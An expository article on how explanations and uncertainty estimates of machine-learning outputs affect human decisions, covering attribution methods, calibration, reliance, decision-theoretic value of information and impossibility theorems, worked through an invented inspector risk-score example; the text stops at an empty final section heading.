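# When explanations of AI outputs help people decide, given uncertainty in inputs and outputs

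## Explanations, uncertainty and the decision to rely on a machine

In machine decision support, a person uses a computer model's output as advice but still makes the final decision. For example, a bank's model scores a loan application and a loan officer approves or refuses it, or a hospital's model estimates a patient's chance of heart disease and a doctor decides what to do next. The output may be a category, a probability or a number on some scale. *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decision support from full automation on the basis that a person makes the final decision.

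Models make mistakes, and people usually can't tell from an output alone whether it is wrong. Designers offer two aids. An *explanation* is information, shown with the output, about why the model produced it. An *uncertainty estimate* indicates how wrong the model's input or output might be.

A person who receives a machine's advice can follow it, reject it in favour of their own judgement, adjust it, or seek more information before deciding, for instance by repeating a measurement or asking a colleague. Adjusting the advice can produce more than a compromise. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are several categories to choose from, the final choice may be one that neither the person nor the machine proposed at the start.

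The running example is an invented one. An inspector receives a risk score and acts if it exceeds 55. A model computes the score from three readings, a, b and c:

score = 50 + 6a + 3b − 4c

Today a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, so the score is 61 and the inspector's rule is to act. Reading a contributed +12, b contributed +3 and c contributed −4. Showing the inspector these three contributions would be an explanation. Telling the inspector how accurate the readings are would be a statement of uncertainty. An error in a reading would change both the score and the contributions.

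### Three kinds of explanation

The inspector's +12, +3 and −4 are a *feature attribution*: an explanation that assigns each input (each "feature") a signed share of the model's output. Real models are rarely this simple, so software has to work the shares out. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, write its result for a case x₀ with d features as

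f(x₀) = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d + E(f(X))

where f(x₀) is the model's output, each Φ is one feature's share, and E(f(X)) is the model's average output, which serves as the reference point. The shares sum exactly to the gap between the output and the reference. That property is *additive completeness*, and it is only one of the senses in which an explanation can be complete. In the inspector's case the reference is 50, the score when all three readings are zero.

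Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that a heart patient's age, 43, has a SHAP value of −0.22, meaning that age lowered this prediction relative to the average. Even if older patients in the data have higher SHAP values for age, the doctor can safely conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at 53 only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms with one feature in each. In other models, changing the age can also change the other features' SHAP values. In one of their plots, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but the prediction for the patient in question falls when only age increases. The inspector's formula is additive, so the inference is safe there.

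*Example-based* explanations show other cases instead of shares. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists several kinds, including similar past cases, prototypes that stand for a whole category, and the training examples that most influenced the model. The loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) showed the three applications in the training data closest to the one under review, with the model's prediction for each. People without technical training tend to find examples easy to understand, but examples are harder to use when even the nearest ones differ substantially from the case being decided. If the house that a model has valued is larger than its closest match but also further from the centre, a buyer has to guess how much each difference is worth. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables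 XAI*, treat this as a loss of *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computes, even if the model's reasoning is bad. They propose a method used by property valuers, who adjust the price of each comparison house for every way in which it differs from the one on sale.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives only the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) credits Wachter and colleagues with one of the earliest methods, which finds such a change without access to the model's internals. Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She will probably treat this as advice.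 If she saves $5,000 a year for two years and reapplies, she will be 34, perhaps with a higher income, but the explanation covered only an applicant who matches her current details in everything except the balance. It doesn't guarantee that the answer will hold two years later, or even that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000. With a simple model it probably would, but she has no way of knowing whether the bank's model is simple.

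### What an uncertainty estimate describes

*Input uncertainty* is doubt about the true values of the data given to the model, for example because a sensor has drifted, a patient's record is out of date, or a form has a gap in it. *Output uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model's output is right, or how close it is. Input uncertainty can cause output uncertainty, but outputs can be doubtful even when every input is exact, because a model only approximates the relationship it is meant to capture. The inspector faces input uncertainty when wondering whether reading a is really 2, and output uncertainty when wondering whether 61 is a fair measure of the risk.

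Researchers also classify uncertainty by whether more training data could reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variability in the outcome that more training examples would not remove. For example, two patients can have identical records but only one falls ill, and more records of the same kind would not help a model predict which one. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better training data could reduce it. A model trained on very few patients over ninety has high epistemic uncertainty about a patient who is ninety-four.

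The border between the two is less firm than these definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can shrink supposedly irreducible uncertainty. A new blood test, for example, might separate the two patients. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model may capture structure in what another model treats as noise. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs and a given kind of model.

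More data from the same source does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) shows with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A label, 0 or 1, can be observed in two places. At the first place, labels are fair coin flips. At the second, a hidden bit fixes the label. The model is trained only on data from the first place but must predict the label at the second. Its uncertainty is epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would be certain of the label. Yet the uncertainty stays at one full bit however much data is added from the first place, while a single observation at the second removes it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on where new data come from as well as on the uncertainty itself. Someone deciding whether to seek more information may therefore gain nothing from more of the same data, even when one observation from elsewhere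 would resolve the uncertainty.

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it reflects how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches that frequency. If it makes ten predictions at 70% confidence and seven are correct, it is calibrated at that level, and if only four are correct, it is overconfident. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows that a calibrated model can still be unable to tell cases apart. Given ten pictures, seven of them of cats, a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Calibration describes groups of predictions, but a person deciding about one case also needs the confidence to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

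### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

*Reliance* is the observable act of following a machine's advice. *Trust* is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People often show one without the other. For example, an overworked clerk may follow a system they distrust because they have no time to do otherwise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. A questionnaire showing that users trust a system more when it comes with explanations is therefore weak evidence that they decide better.

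Crossing the person's choice with the quality of the advice gives four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An inspector who acts on the score of 61 when there is no hazard has over-relied on the machine, and one who dismisses the score when the hazard is real has under-relied on it. An aid that makes people follow advice more often, regardless of whether the advice is good, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm each error does.

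The table can't show whether the advice changed anyone's decision. An inspector who had decided to act before seeing the score is counted in the same cell as one who decided to act because of it. For this reason, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The informative cases are then people who start out wrong and switch to follow correct advice, and people who start out right and keep their decision despite incorrect advice.

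Scoring reliance by outcome can also be unfair to the person. Suppose a machine is right nine times in ten, the person alone is right six times in ten, and nothing marks the present case as unusual. Following the machine is sensible, but if the machine turns out to be wrong, the table still records over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this scoring outcome-graded and proposes a strategy-graded alternative, in which reliance is appropriate whenever the machine's expected performance is better than the person's. The alternative seems the better standard for judging people. The outcome-graded version is still useful for judging aids, because an explanation or an uncertainty estimate is meant to mark some cases as unusual, and an aid that did so would reduce errors of both kinds.

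Overall performance can also be judged against different baselines. *Augmentation* means the person and machine together do better than the person alone. *Complementary performance*, which some papers call synergy, means the pair does better than either alone. If the person scores 70, the machine 85 and the pair 80, there is augmentation but not complementary performance, and on accuracy alone it would have been better to use only the machine.

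That pattern is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone. The same team found much the same in 2024, in studies of mostly older, non-generative systems. The second figure rests on far fewer comparisons than the first, and results vary a great deal between studies, so neither average predicts much about a particular workplace. But a paper that reports only an improvement over unaided people hasn't shown that the combination beats the AI alone.

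Complementary performance may not always be possible. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it is possible only if a machine becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range between those two levels of ability narrows as the overlap between person and machine grows.

### The case for offering both aids

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) made an early argument for combining explanations with uncertainty in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*. They considered military coalitions, where an analyst may have to use an ally's unfamiliar system on data unlike anything in its training, with no time to learn from experience where it fails. The analyst needs to decide quickly how much to trust the system in each case. (This "trust calibration" differs from the calibration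 of a model's confidence.) Tomsett and colleagues proposed that interpretability, which lets a person understand the reasons for an output, shows what the system "knows", and that uncertainty awareness shows what it does not.

Their example is a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles in images. In one image, the explanation highlights the vehicle's camouflage as the basis for the classification. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and suspects a mistake. An uncertainty estimate might well not have revealed it, since the pattern was familiar from training. In another image, the camouflage is new and the classifier's epistemic uncertainty is high, which gives the analyst reason not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst here, because the image lies outside the range in which the classifier's internal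 features are meaningful.

So the core of the argument is that each aid catches an error the other can miss. For this to work, the analyst must know something relevant that the model doesn't, such as how the enemy uses paint. Without that knowledge, the first explanation only shows the analyst some camouflage. The uncertainty estimate must also rise when the input is strange, which may not happen with a standard way of estimating epistemic uncertainty. This method trains several copies of a model and measures how much they disagree, but Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

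Tomsett and colleagues reported no experiment and described their scenario as somewhat contrived. They also identified two gaps where explanation and uncertainty overlap. *Uncertainty attribution* explains which inputs make a prediction uncertain. *Explanation uncertainty* is how much an explanation would change if the inputs, the model or the explanation method varied within plausible limits; they knew of only one study of it. Research on both has grown since, but mostly separately. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers on uncertainty arising from data, models, explanation methods and human users. It found that most dealt with one source at a time, and that there was little evidence on how any of this uncertainty changes people's decisions.

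## What an explanation can add to a decision in principle

If an experiment finds that explanations did not improve people's decisions, the explanations may have been poor, or the task may have left little for any explanation to improve. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to tell which. They use decision theory to calculate how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the information in a task, then compare that with how much people gain from an explanation.

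### The value of information

In this framework, a decision task consists of the actions a person can choose from, the states the world might be in, a prior probability for each state, and a utility function u(a, s), which gives the score for taking action a when the true state is s. The person doesn't know the state but sees a *signal*, meaning any information available before the choice, such as the features of the case, the model's prediction or an explanation.

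Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, illustrate the same ideas with an umbrella. The right choice scores 0, carrying an umbrella on a dry day scores −50, and going without one in the rain scores −100. To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose it rains on 40% of days. Always carrying the umbrella scores −30 on average and never carrying it scores −40, so a person with no other information should always carry it. In symbols, the best score without a signal is

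R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)]

which means: work out the average utility of each action from the prior probabilities alone, and take the highest.

Now suppose the person can look at the sky. Half of all mornings are cloudy, and rain follows 70% of cloudy mornings but only 10% of clear ones. The best policy is to carry the umbrella on cloudy mornings, which scores −15 on average, and leave it at home on clear ones, which scores −10. The overall average is −12.5. The general formula is

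R_V = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ]

For each signal v that the person might see, find the action with the highest average utility given that signal, then average those best scores according to how often each signal occurs. The *value of information* is the improvement over having no signal:

Δ = R_V − R_∅

For the sky it is −12.5 − (−30), or 17.5 points.

A signal has value only if it can change the choice. With these scores, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. If the chance were 35% under a clear sky and 45% under clouds, the person should carry the umbrella every day, and looking at the sky would have no value even though it improved the forecast.

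R_V is the score of an ideal agent who knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state, updates by the rules of probability, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. This agent can still be wrong in a particular case, because the signal may not determine the state, but nobody who sees the same signal can do better on average. Guo and colleagues therefore use R_V as a benchmark for real people.

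### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Explanation software usually takes the features X and the prediction Ŷ and computes an explanation Z from them. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who already has X and Ŷ gains nothing from Z:

R_{X,Ŷ,Z} = R_{X,Ŷ}

Adding the explanation to the features and the prediction does not change the best average score.

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called a source of information P more informative than a source Q if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with P any result they can achieve with Q. He showed that this holds whenever Q is what economists now call a *garbling* of P, which means that someone could produce Q from P by a possibly random process that doesn't depend on the true state. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023)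 writes this as Q = PM. Here P and Q are tables giving the probability of each observation in each state, and M, which must be the same in every state, gives the probability of turning each observation from P into each observation from Q.

The theorem holds because anyone who has P can garble it themselves and then act as they would have acted on Q. For example, if a friend advises "take an umbrella" whenever the sky is cloudy, the advice is a garbling of the sky, so it can't help someone who has already seen the same sky and knows the odds of rain.

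The theorem applies in both directions here, so adding the explanation to the features and the prediction doesn't change the score. The explanation can't raise the score, because anyone with the features and the prediction can produce it by running the software. It can't lower the score either, because anyone who has it can ignore it.

The inspector's three readings, for example, give contributions of +12, +3 and −4 whether or not there is a hazard, so an inspector who has the readings learns nothing more about the hazard from the contributions. Some explanation methods use random sampling and give slightly different contributions on each run, but the result still holds if the randomness is unrelated to the hazard, because, as Börgers points out, pure noise is always redundant.

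Explanations can still be useful. By the same argument, the prediction is also redundant for an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs, yet predictions plainly help people. So an explanation of this kind can help only someone who can't extract all the relevant information from the features and the prediction unaided.

Guo and colleagues describe several reasons people may not make the best decision. Some people decide as if they saw the features imprecisely, and an explanation may present the important part in a more usable form. Others understand the odds but choose erratically, perhaps for lack of time. These people can compare the explanation with their own understanding of the problem. For example, an inspector who knows that a high reading of c normally goes with danger has a reason to doubt a score that c has lowered. Guo and colleagues therefore reject the argument that explanations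 aid decisions only if they let people verify the advice.

A person who knows nothing about how the readings relate to hazards, or about how often the model is right, has no basis for judging the contributions. To help that person, an explanation would have to contain direct information about the state, such as an estimate of output uncertainty in the form of the probability that the prediction is correct. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often leave such estimates out of explainable AI.

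### Three measures of an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues define three values to calculate in turn. The *theoretic value* is

R_X − R_∅

or how much an ideal agent gains from the features compared with knowing only the prior probabilities. It is the same for every explanation of this kind. As Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, puts it, the upper limit belongs to the task and not to the method. If the theoretic value is small, the task is a poor place to test explanations, because even perfect use of the features would barely improve decisions.

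The *human-complementary value* takes account of what people can already do:

R_X − R_{A^H}

A^H stands for people's decisions without the explanation, and R_{A^H} is the score of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions. The difference is the useful information in the features that the decisions don't already reflect. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) present a similar idea in a philosophy paper, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. In their example, Alice comes home from a work trip with a tan and tells Bob that she was just in Rome. That is a good explanation of the tan if Bob didn't know where she had been, but it may be a poor one if he did.

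However, R_{A^H} can make people's decisions look better than they are. Someone who got every yes-or-no decision wrong would need a lot of help, but an ideal agent could reverse each decision and score perfectly, so the complementary value would be zero. Complementary value measures the information missing from people's decisions, which isn't always how much those decisions could improve.

People may also know things that the model does not. In Tomsett and colleagues' scenario, for example, an analyst knew how the enemy painted its vehicles. To check for such knowledge, Guo and colleagues give the ideal agent people's unaided decisions as well as the model's inputs. If the agent's score rises, people had useful information of their own, and the upper limit has to include it.

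The *behavioural value* is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, as measured in an experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always taking the best fixed action. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, since just telling people the prior probabilities could have helped.

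The main worked example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5 in either case, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 50%. The disease is heart dysfunction, defined by blood tests, and the data are hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline R_∅. The baseline must therefore be about 0.5, which a doctor can guarantee by never ordering a biopsy, and an ideal doctor would score about 0.62.

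The figure of 0.12 depends on how Guo and colleagues handled the X-rays. Every image is unique, so an agent who memorised the data would appear perfect. To avoid this, they grouped similar images and estimated the odds of disease within each group. Grouping is a garbling, which can lose information, so the true value could be higher.

The complementary value was also about 0.12, so the "human" decisions captured very little of the available information. But Guo and colleagues simulated those decisions by applying a set of rules to radiologists' written reports. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation and gives some reason to think the task leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much real doctors would gain from an explanation.

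### Two experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues also applied their measures to two published experiments with real participants. In one of these, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented by paid writers. The model was right 87% of the time. Each group of 80 people saw a different display, and each person judged 20 reviews. The *heatmap* shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model, while the *random heatmap* shaded ten words chosen at random. The *examples* were two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

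| What people saw with the review | Accuracy in the original study | Gain in the re-analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| Machine's label | 61.9% | comparison group |
| Label and examples | 69.7% | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Label and random heatmap | – | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Label and a statement that the machine is 87% accurate | 74.6% | – |

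In the other experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested four kinds of explanation on people judging whether book and beer reviews were positive. The re-analysis produced eight estimates of the effect, all near zero, ranging from −0.02 to +0.01. Only one interval clearly excluded zero, for beer reviews with highlighted evidence for both possible answers (−0.02, interval −0.03 to −0.01).

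Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to the information that people lacked. In the hotel task, people's decisions without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the available value, and the heatmaps and examples contained useful information that those decisions lacked. In the sentiment task, almost none of the explanations contained useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the null result, which is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known and for only two experiments. The comparison groups also differed. In the sentiment experiment, the comparison group saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction, which made it harder for explanations to improve on that group's decisions.

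The gain from random heatmaps is harder to explain, because randomly shaded words contain no information about whether a review is genuine. The comparison group saw the machine's label but no statement of its accuracy. We can infer this because the re-analysed gains for examples and real heatmaps match the differences from the label-only group in Lai and Tan's data. So the random shading was the only thing added, and it produced about two thirds of the gain from the real heatmap.

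The likely reason is that it made people follow the machine more. Lai and Tan found that people with random heatmaps followed the label 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw the label alone. With real heatmaps the figure was 78.7%. Suppose people followed the label equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a choice between two answers, their accuracy would then be

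0.87f + 0.13(1 − f)

where f is how often they follow the label. They are correct when they follow a right label or reject a wrong one. This gives about 67% for the random heatmaps and 71% for the real ones, while the actual figures were about 69% and 72.5%. Most of the gain in both groups could therefore have come from following a good machine more often, with little improvement in knowing when it was wrong.

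*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following a machine too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. The random heatmaps seem mainly to have reduced the loss from following too little. If the machine had been right only half the time, the same increase in following would not have helped, and with a worse machine it would have done harm. Other additions to the display had a similar effect. Telling people that the machine was 87% accurate led to higher accuracy than any of the explanations, and even falsely telling them that it was 50% accurate led to better results than showing the label alone.

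A positive behavioural value is therefore weak evidence that people used the information in an explanation. In this experiment, the best estimate of what the heatmap's content added is 0.03, the difference between the real and random versions, and the intervals for the two overlap a great deal. This comparison is possible only in experiments that include a meaningless explanation as a control.

There is better evidence that an explanation's content can matter when it points to information people lack. Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's. They labelled two of the six features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that only the model could use them. Seeing the model's estimate without an explanation reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points,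 and adding SHAP values made little difference (5.88 points, 5.47 to 6.28). When the SHAP values came with highlights on the features through which the model's estimate added most to people's own judgement, the reduction was 6.94 points (6.50 to 7.38). When the model used only the four features people understood, the reduction with highlights was 5.31 points, so highlighting alone was probably not what helped. However, the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge deliberately, and the extra gain was still only about one percentage point.

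### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that the agent has everything the software used to compute the explanation. But a doctor may see only a summary of a patient's record while the model reads the whole record. If the explanation names an old test result that the summary left out, the doctor learns a new fact. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that, in their own method, an explanation based on detailed images can be informative to someone who sees only the coarse groups.

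The ideal agent also knows exactly how signals relate to states. No real inspector does, so even one who reasons perfectly could learn from an explanation. The contributions reveal something about the model's formula, which reflects training data that the inspector may never have seen.

A report of measurement error can be new information even to the ideal agent. Two instruments may both give a reading of a = 2 when one is accurate to within 0.1 and the other only to within 1. Nothing in the reading or the score reveals which instrument produced it, so the report is not a function of the features and the prediction, and the theorem doesn't cover it. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions and not a result that Guo and colleagues report. If W is the error report, then

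R_{X,Ŷ,W} ≥ R_{X,Ŷ}

because the agent can always ignore W. The left side is strictly larger if W sometimes changes which action is best.

Information about the error in a reading can help an ideal agent only if that error varies between cases in a way that the features don't show. If every reading came from the same instrument with the same typical error, the agent would already have allowed for it. A model's uncertainty estimates, such as a confidence score or the disagreement between several copies of the model, are also usually computed from the features. They are therefore as redundant to an ideal agent as an explanation is, although they may help people a great deal.

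A report of error can reverse the inspector's decision. Suppose that acting requires at least a 90% probability that the true score, the one that exact readings would give, exceeds 55. This threshold is right if acting on a real hazard is worth +1, acting needlessly is worth −9 and doing nothing is worth 0. The recorded score is 61. Assume that the inspector has no other information about the true score, and that errors in the score follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation of the error is 3 points, the probability that the true score exceeds 55 is about 98%, and the inspector should act. If it is 6 points, the probability is about 84%, and the inspector should not. The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The recorded score and the contributions of +12, +3 and −4 are the same in each case.

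Suppose that half of all scores of 61 have the smaller error and half the larger, and the inspector can't tell which. The overall probability is then about 91%, so the inspector should always act, which gives an average score of about 0.09. If a report gave the error for each case, the inspector would act only in the more precise half and average about 0.39. The report is therefore worth about 0.3 per case. If the two possible standard deviations were 1 and 4 points, the inspector should act either way, and the report would be worth nothing.

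## Complete and incomplete explanations

The inspector's list of contributions (+12 from a, +3 from b and −4 from c) accounts for the full difference between the reference score of 50 and today's score of 61, but it doesn't show how accurate the readings are. Researchers use "complete" for at least four properties, so whether the list is a complete explanation depends on which one is meant.

### Four meanings of "complete"

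The first is additive completeness: as with SHAP, the shares sum to the gap between the output and a reference output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, let the reference come from any *baseline* μ, which can be one case or a collection of cases:

Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

where Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ is feature j's share of model f's output for case x. SHAP's baseline is the training data. Another common method, *integrated gradients*, usually takes a single case x′ as its baseline, such as an all-black image. Its formula is then

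Φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The software moves in a straight line from the baseline case to the real one, averages the output's slope with respect to feature j along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the feature to get its share. For reading a, the slope is 6 everywhere and the reading goes from 0 to 2, so its share is +12.

An explanation can also be complete in *coverage*, meaning that it mentions everything the model used. It can be faithful *across cases*, so that it still describes the model correctly when the inputs change. And it can include the uncertainty in the inputs and the output. The inspector might see any of these, with 50 as the reference:

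| What the inspector sees | Adds up to 61 | Covers all three readings | Holds for other readings | Includes uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+12 from a" | No | No | No | No |
| "+11 from a" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "+12 from a, +3 from b, −4 from c" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The full formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The full formula and "a is accurate to within 1" | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a only |

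"+12 from a" omits the other inputs' net contribution of −1, which looks negligible. But if b were 9 and c were 7, they would contribute +27 and −28, which also net to −1, and an inspector who saw only a's share couldn't distinguish that case from today's. The full list distinguishes the two cases but doesn't account for error in a. If a were really 1, the score would be 55 and the inspector shouldn't act, and the list doesn't show how likely that is.

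### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed the terms *sound* and *complete* from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. "+12 from a" is sound but incomplete. "+11 from a" is unsound because it includes the effects of b and c. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, restate the pair as specificity and generality, which brings "complete" closer to faithfulness across cases. For example, a complete understanding of why a pencil falls off a desk also covers other falling things.

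Kulesza and colleagues tested both properties on 17 people with no background in computer science. Each person listened to up to eight songs chosen by a working music recommender and said why they thought it had picked each one. The recommender found artists through 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, branching sets of rules about features such as loudness and tempo. The researchers explained the choices on paper sheets. To make the explanations less sound, they replaced the 100 trees on the sheet with one tree that imitated them, or with a rule about a single feature. To make them less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

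People who received the most sound and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding. Most people who received explanations with medium levels of both scored near the bottom, though the researchers had expected those levels to work best. High soundness with low completeness also led to poor understanding. Low soundness with high completeness gave the second-best average, but that group included the three people who trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't see why the explanation "keeps going back" to loudness.

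The study had only four or five people in each group, so the order of the groups could easily be due to chance. It also measured how well participants understood the recommender, not the quality of their decisions. Only two participants mentioned the system's confidence, once each, so including uncertainty doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. All the participants had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but each of them at some point assumed that it used other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice, so readers may not realise that such a list is complete.

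### What an additively complete attribution can't tell you

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed, as the doctor in Günther and colleagues' example was tempted to do with a patient's age. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unreliable for any attribution method that is both complete and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the same share it would give for that feature's function alone.

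In the inspector's original model, reading a adds 6 points per unit. Suppose that in a second version it adds 18 points per unit up to a = 1 and subtracts 6 points per unit beyond that. In both versions, a adds 12 points at a = 2 and none at the baseline of a = 0, so any complete and linear method must give it a share of +12. Yet a reading slightly higher than 2 would raise the score in the original and lower it in the second version.

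The theorem extends this to almost any behaviour that a person might want to detect, under two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the person is asking about. An all-black image or a varied set of training data normally does.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any specified way inside that range and to follow different straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

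Take any two behaviours that someone wants to tell apart, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". For any rule that guesses between them from the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly ruling it out when the first is present, each measured on the model for which it is lowest. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than flipping a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded an eligibility rule had no effect on the results because its Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP) were close to zero, but values close to zero don't justify that conclusion.

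The least favourable model is a harsh standard, since people don't train models to defeat their explanations, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for the output at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on which way to move a feature and whether it mattered. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better on tabular data. No method beat guessing on images, but that test treated single pixels as features, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

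Despite the theorem, the shares still correctly account for the gap between the output and the reference. If the inspector knows that the model is linear and that the baseline is zero, a share of +12 at a = 2 implies 6 points per unit. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case itself, reliably gives the effect of small enough changes. For larger changes, the inspector can run the model again with a = 2.5 and read off the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind, and there seems to be little reason to prefer an attribution for a question about one specific change.

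### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Two explanation programs can give different shares for the same prediction and both be correct, for example because they use different baselines. If the inspector's software measured from a typical day with a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 1, the reference score would be 58, and the explanation of 61 would be +3 from a and nothing from b or c. The +12 and the +3 are both correct because the first compares today with a day when every reading is zero, and the second compares it with a typical day.

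Methods can disagree even with the same baseline if features interact. Suppose the score is 50 + 12a²b, with a and b both equal to 1 today and a baseline of zero for each. The 12 extra points appear only when neither reading is zero, so there is no obvious way to divide them. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the readings could change from the baseline to today's values. Whichever reading changes last gets all 12 points, so each gets 6 on average. Integrated gradients changes both readings together, and gives 8 to a and 4 to b because the score is more sensitive to a along the way. Both answers add up to 12. The linearity axiom rules out neither answer, because it applies only to models in which features don't interact.

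The gradient is 24 for a and 12 for b. These are rates of change at today's readings, so they aren't meant to add up to 12. An analyst who asks where the 12 points came from needs different numbers from one who asks what a small change would do, but software often presents both sets of numbers as the "importance" of a feature.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when two inputs nearly duplicate each other, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has another meaning here, that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. If b and c always rise and fall together, one model may rely mainly on b while another, equally accurate, relies mainly on c. A faithful ranking has to put b first for one model and c first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same for both is either wrong about one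 model or leaves b and c unranked. An inspector who wants to know which reading matters in the world can't tell from the data, so leaving them unranked seems the most honest choice.

### What wrong explanations do to people

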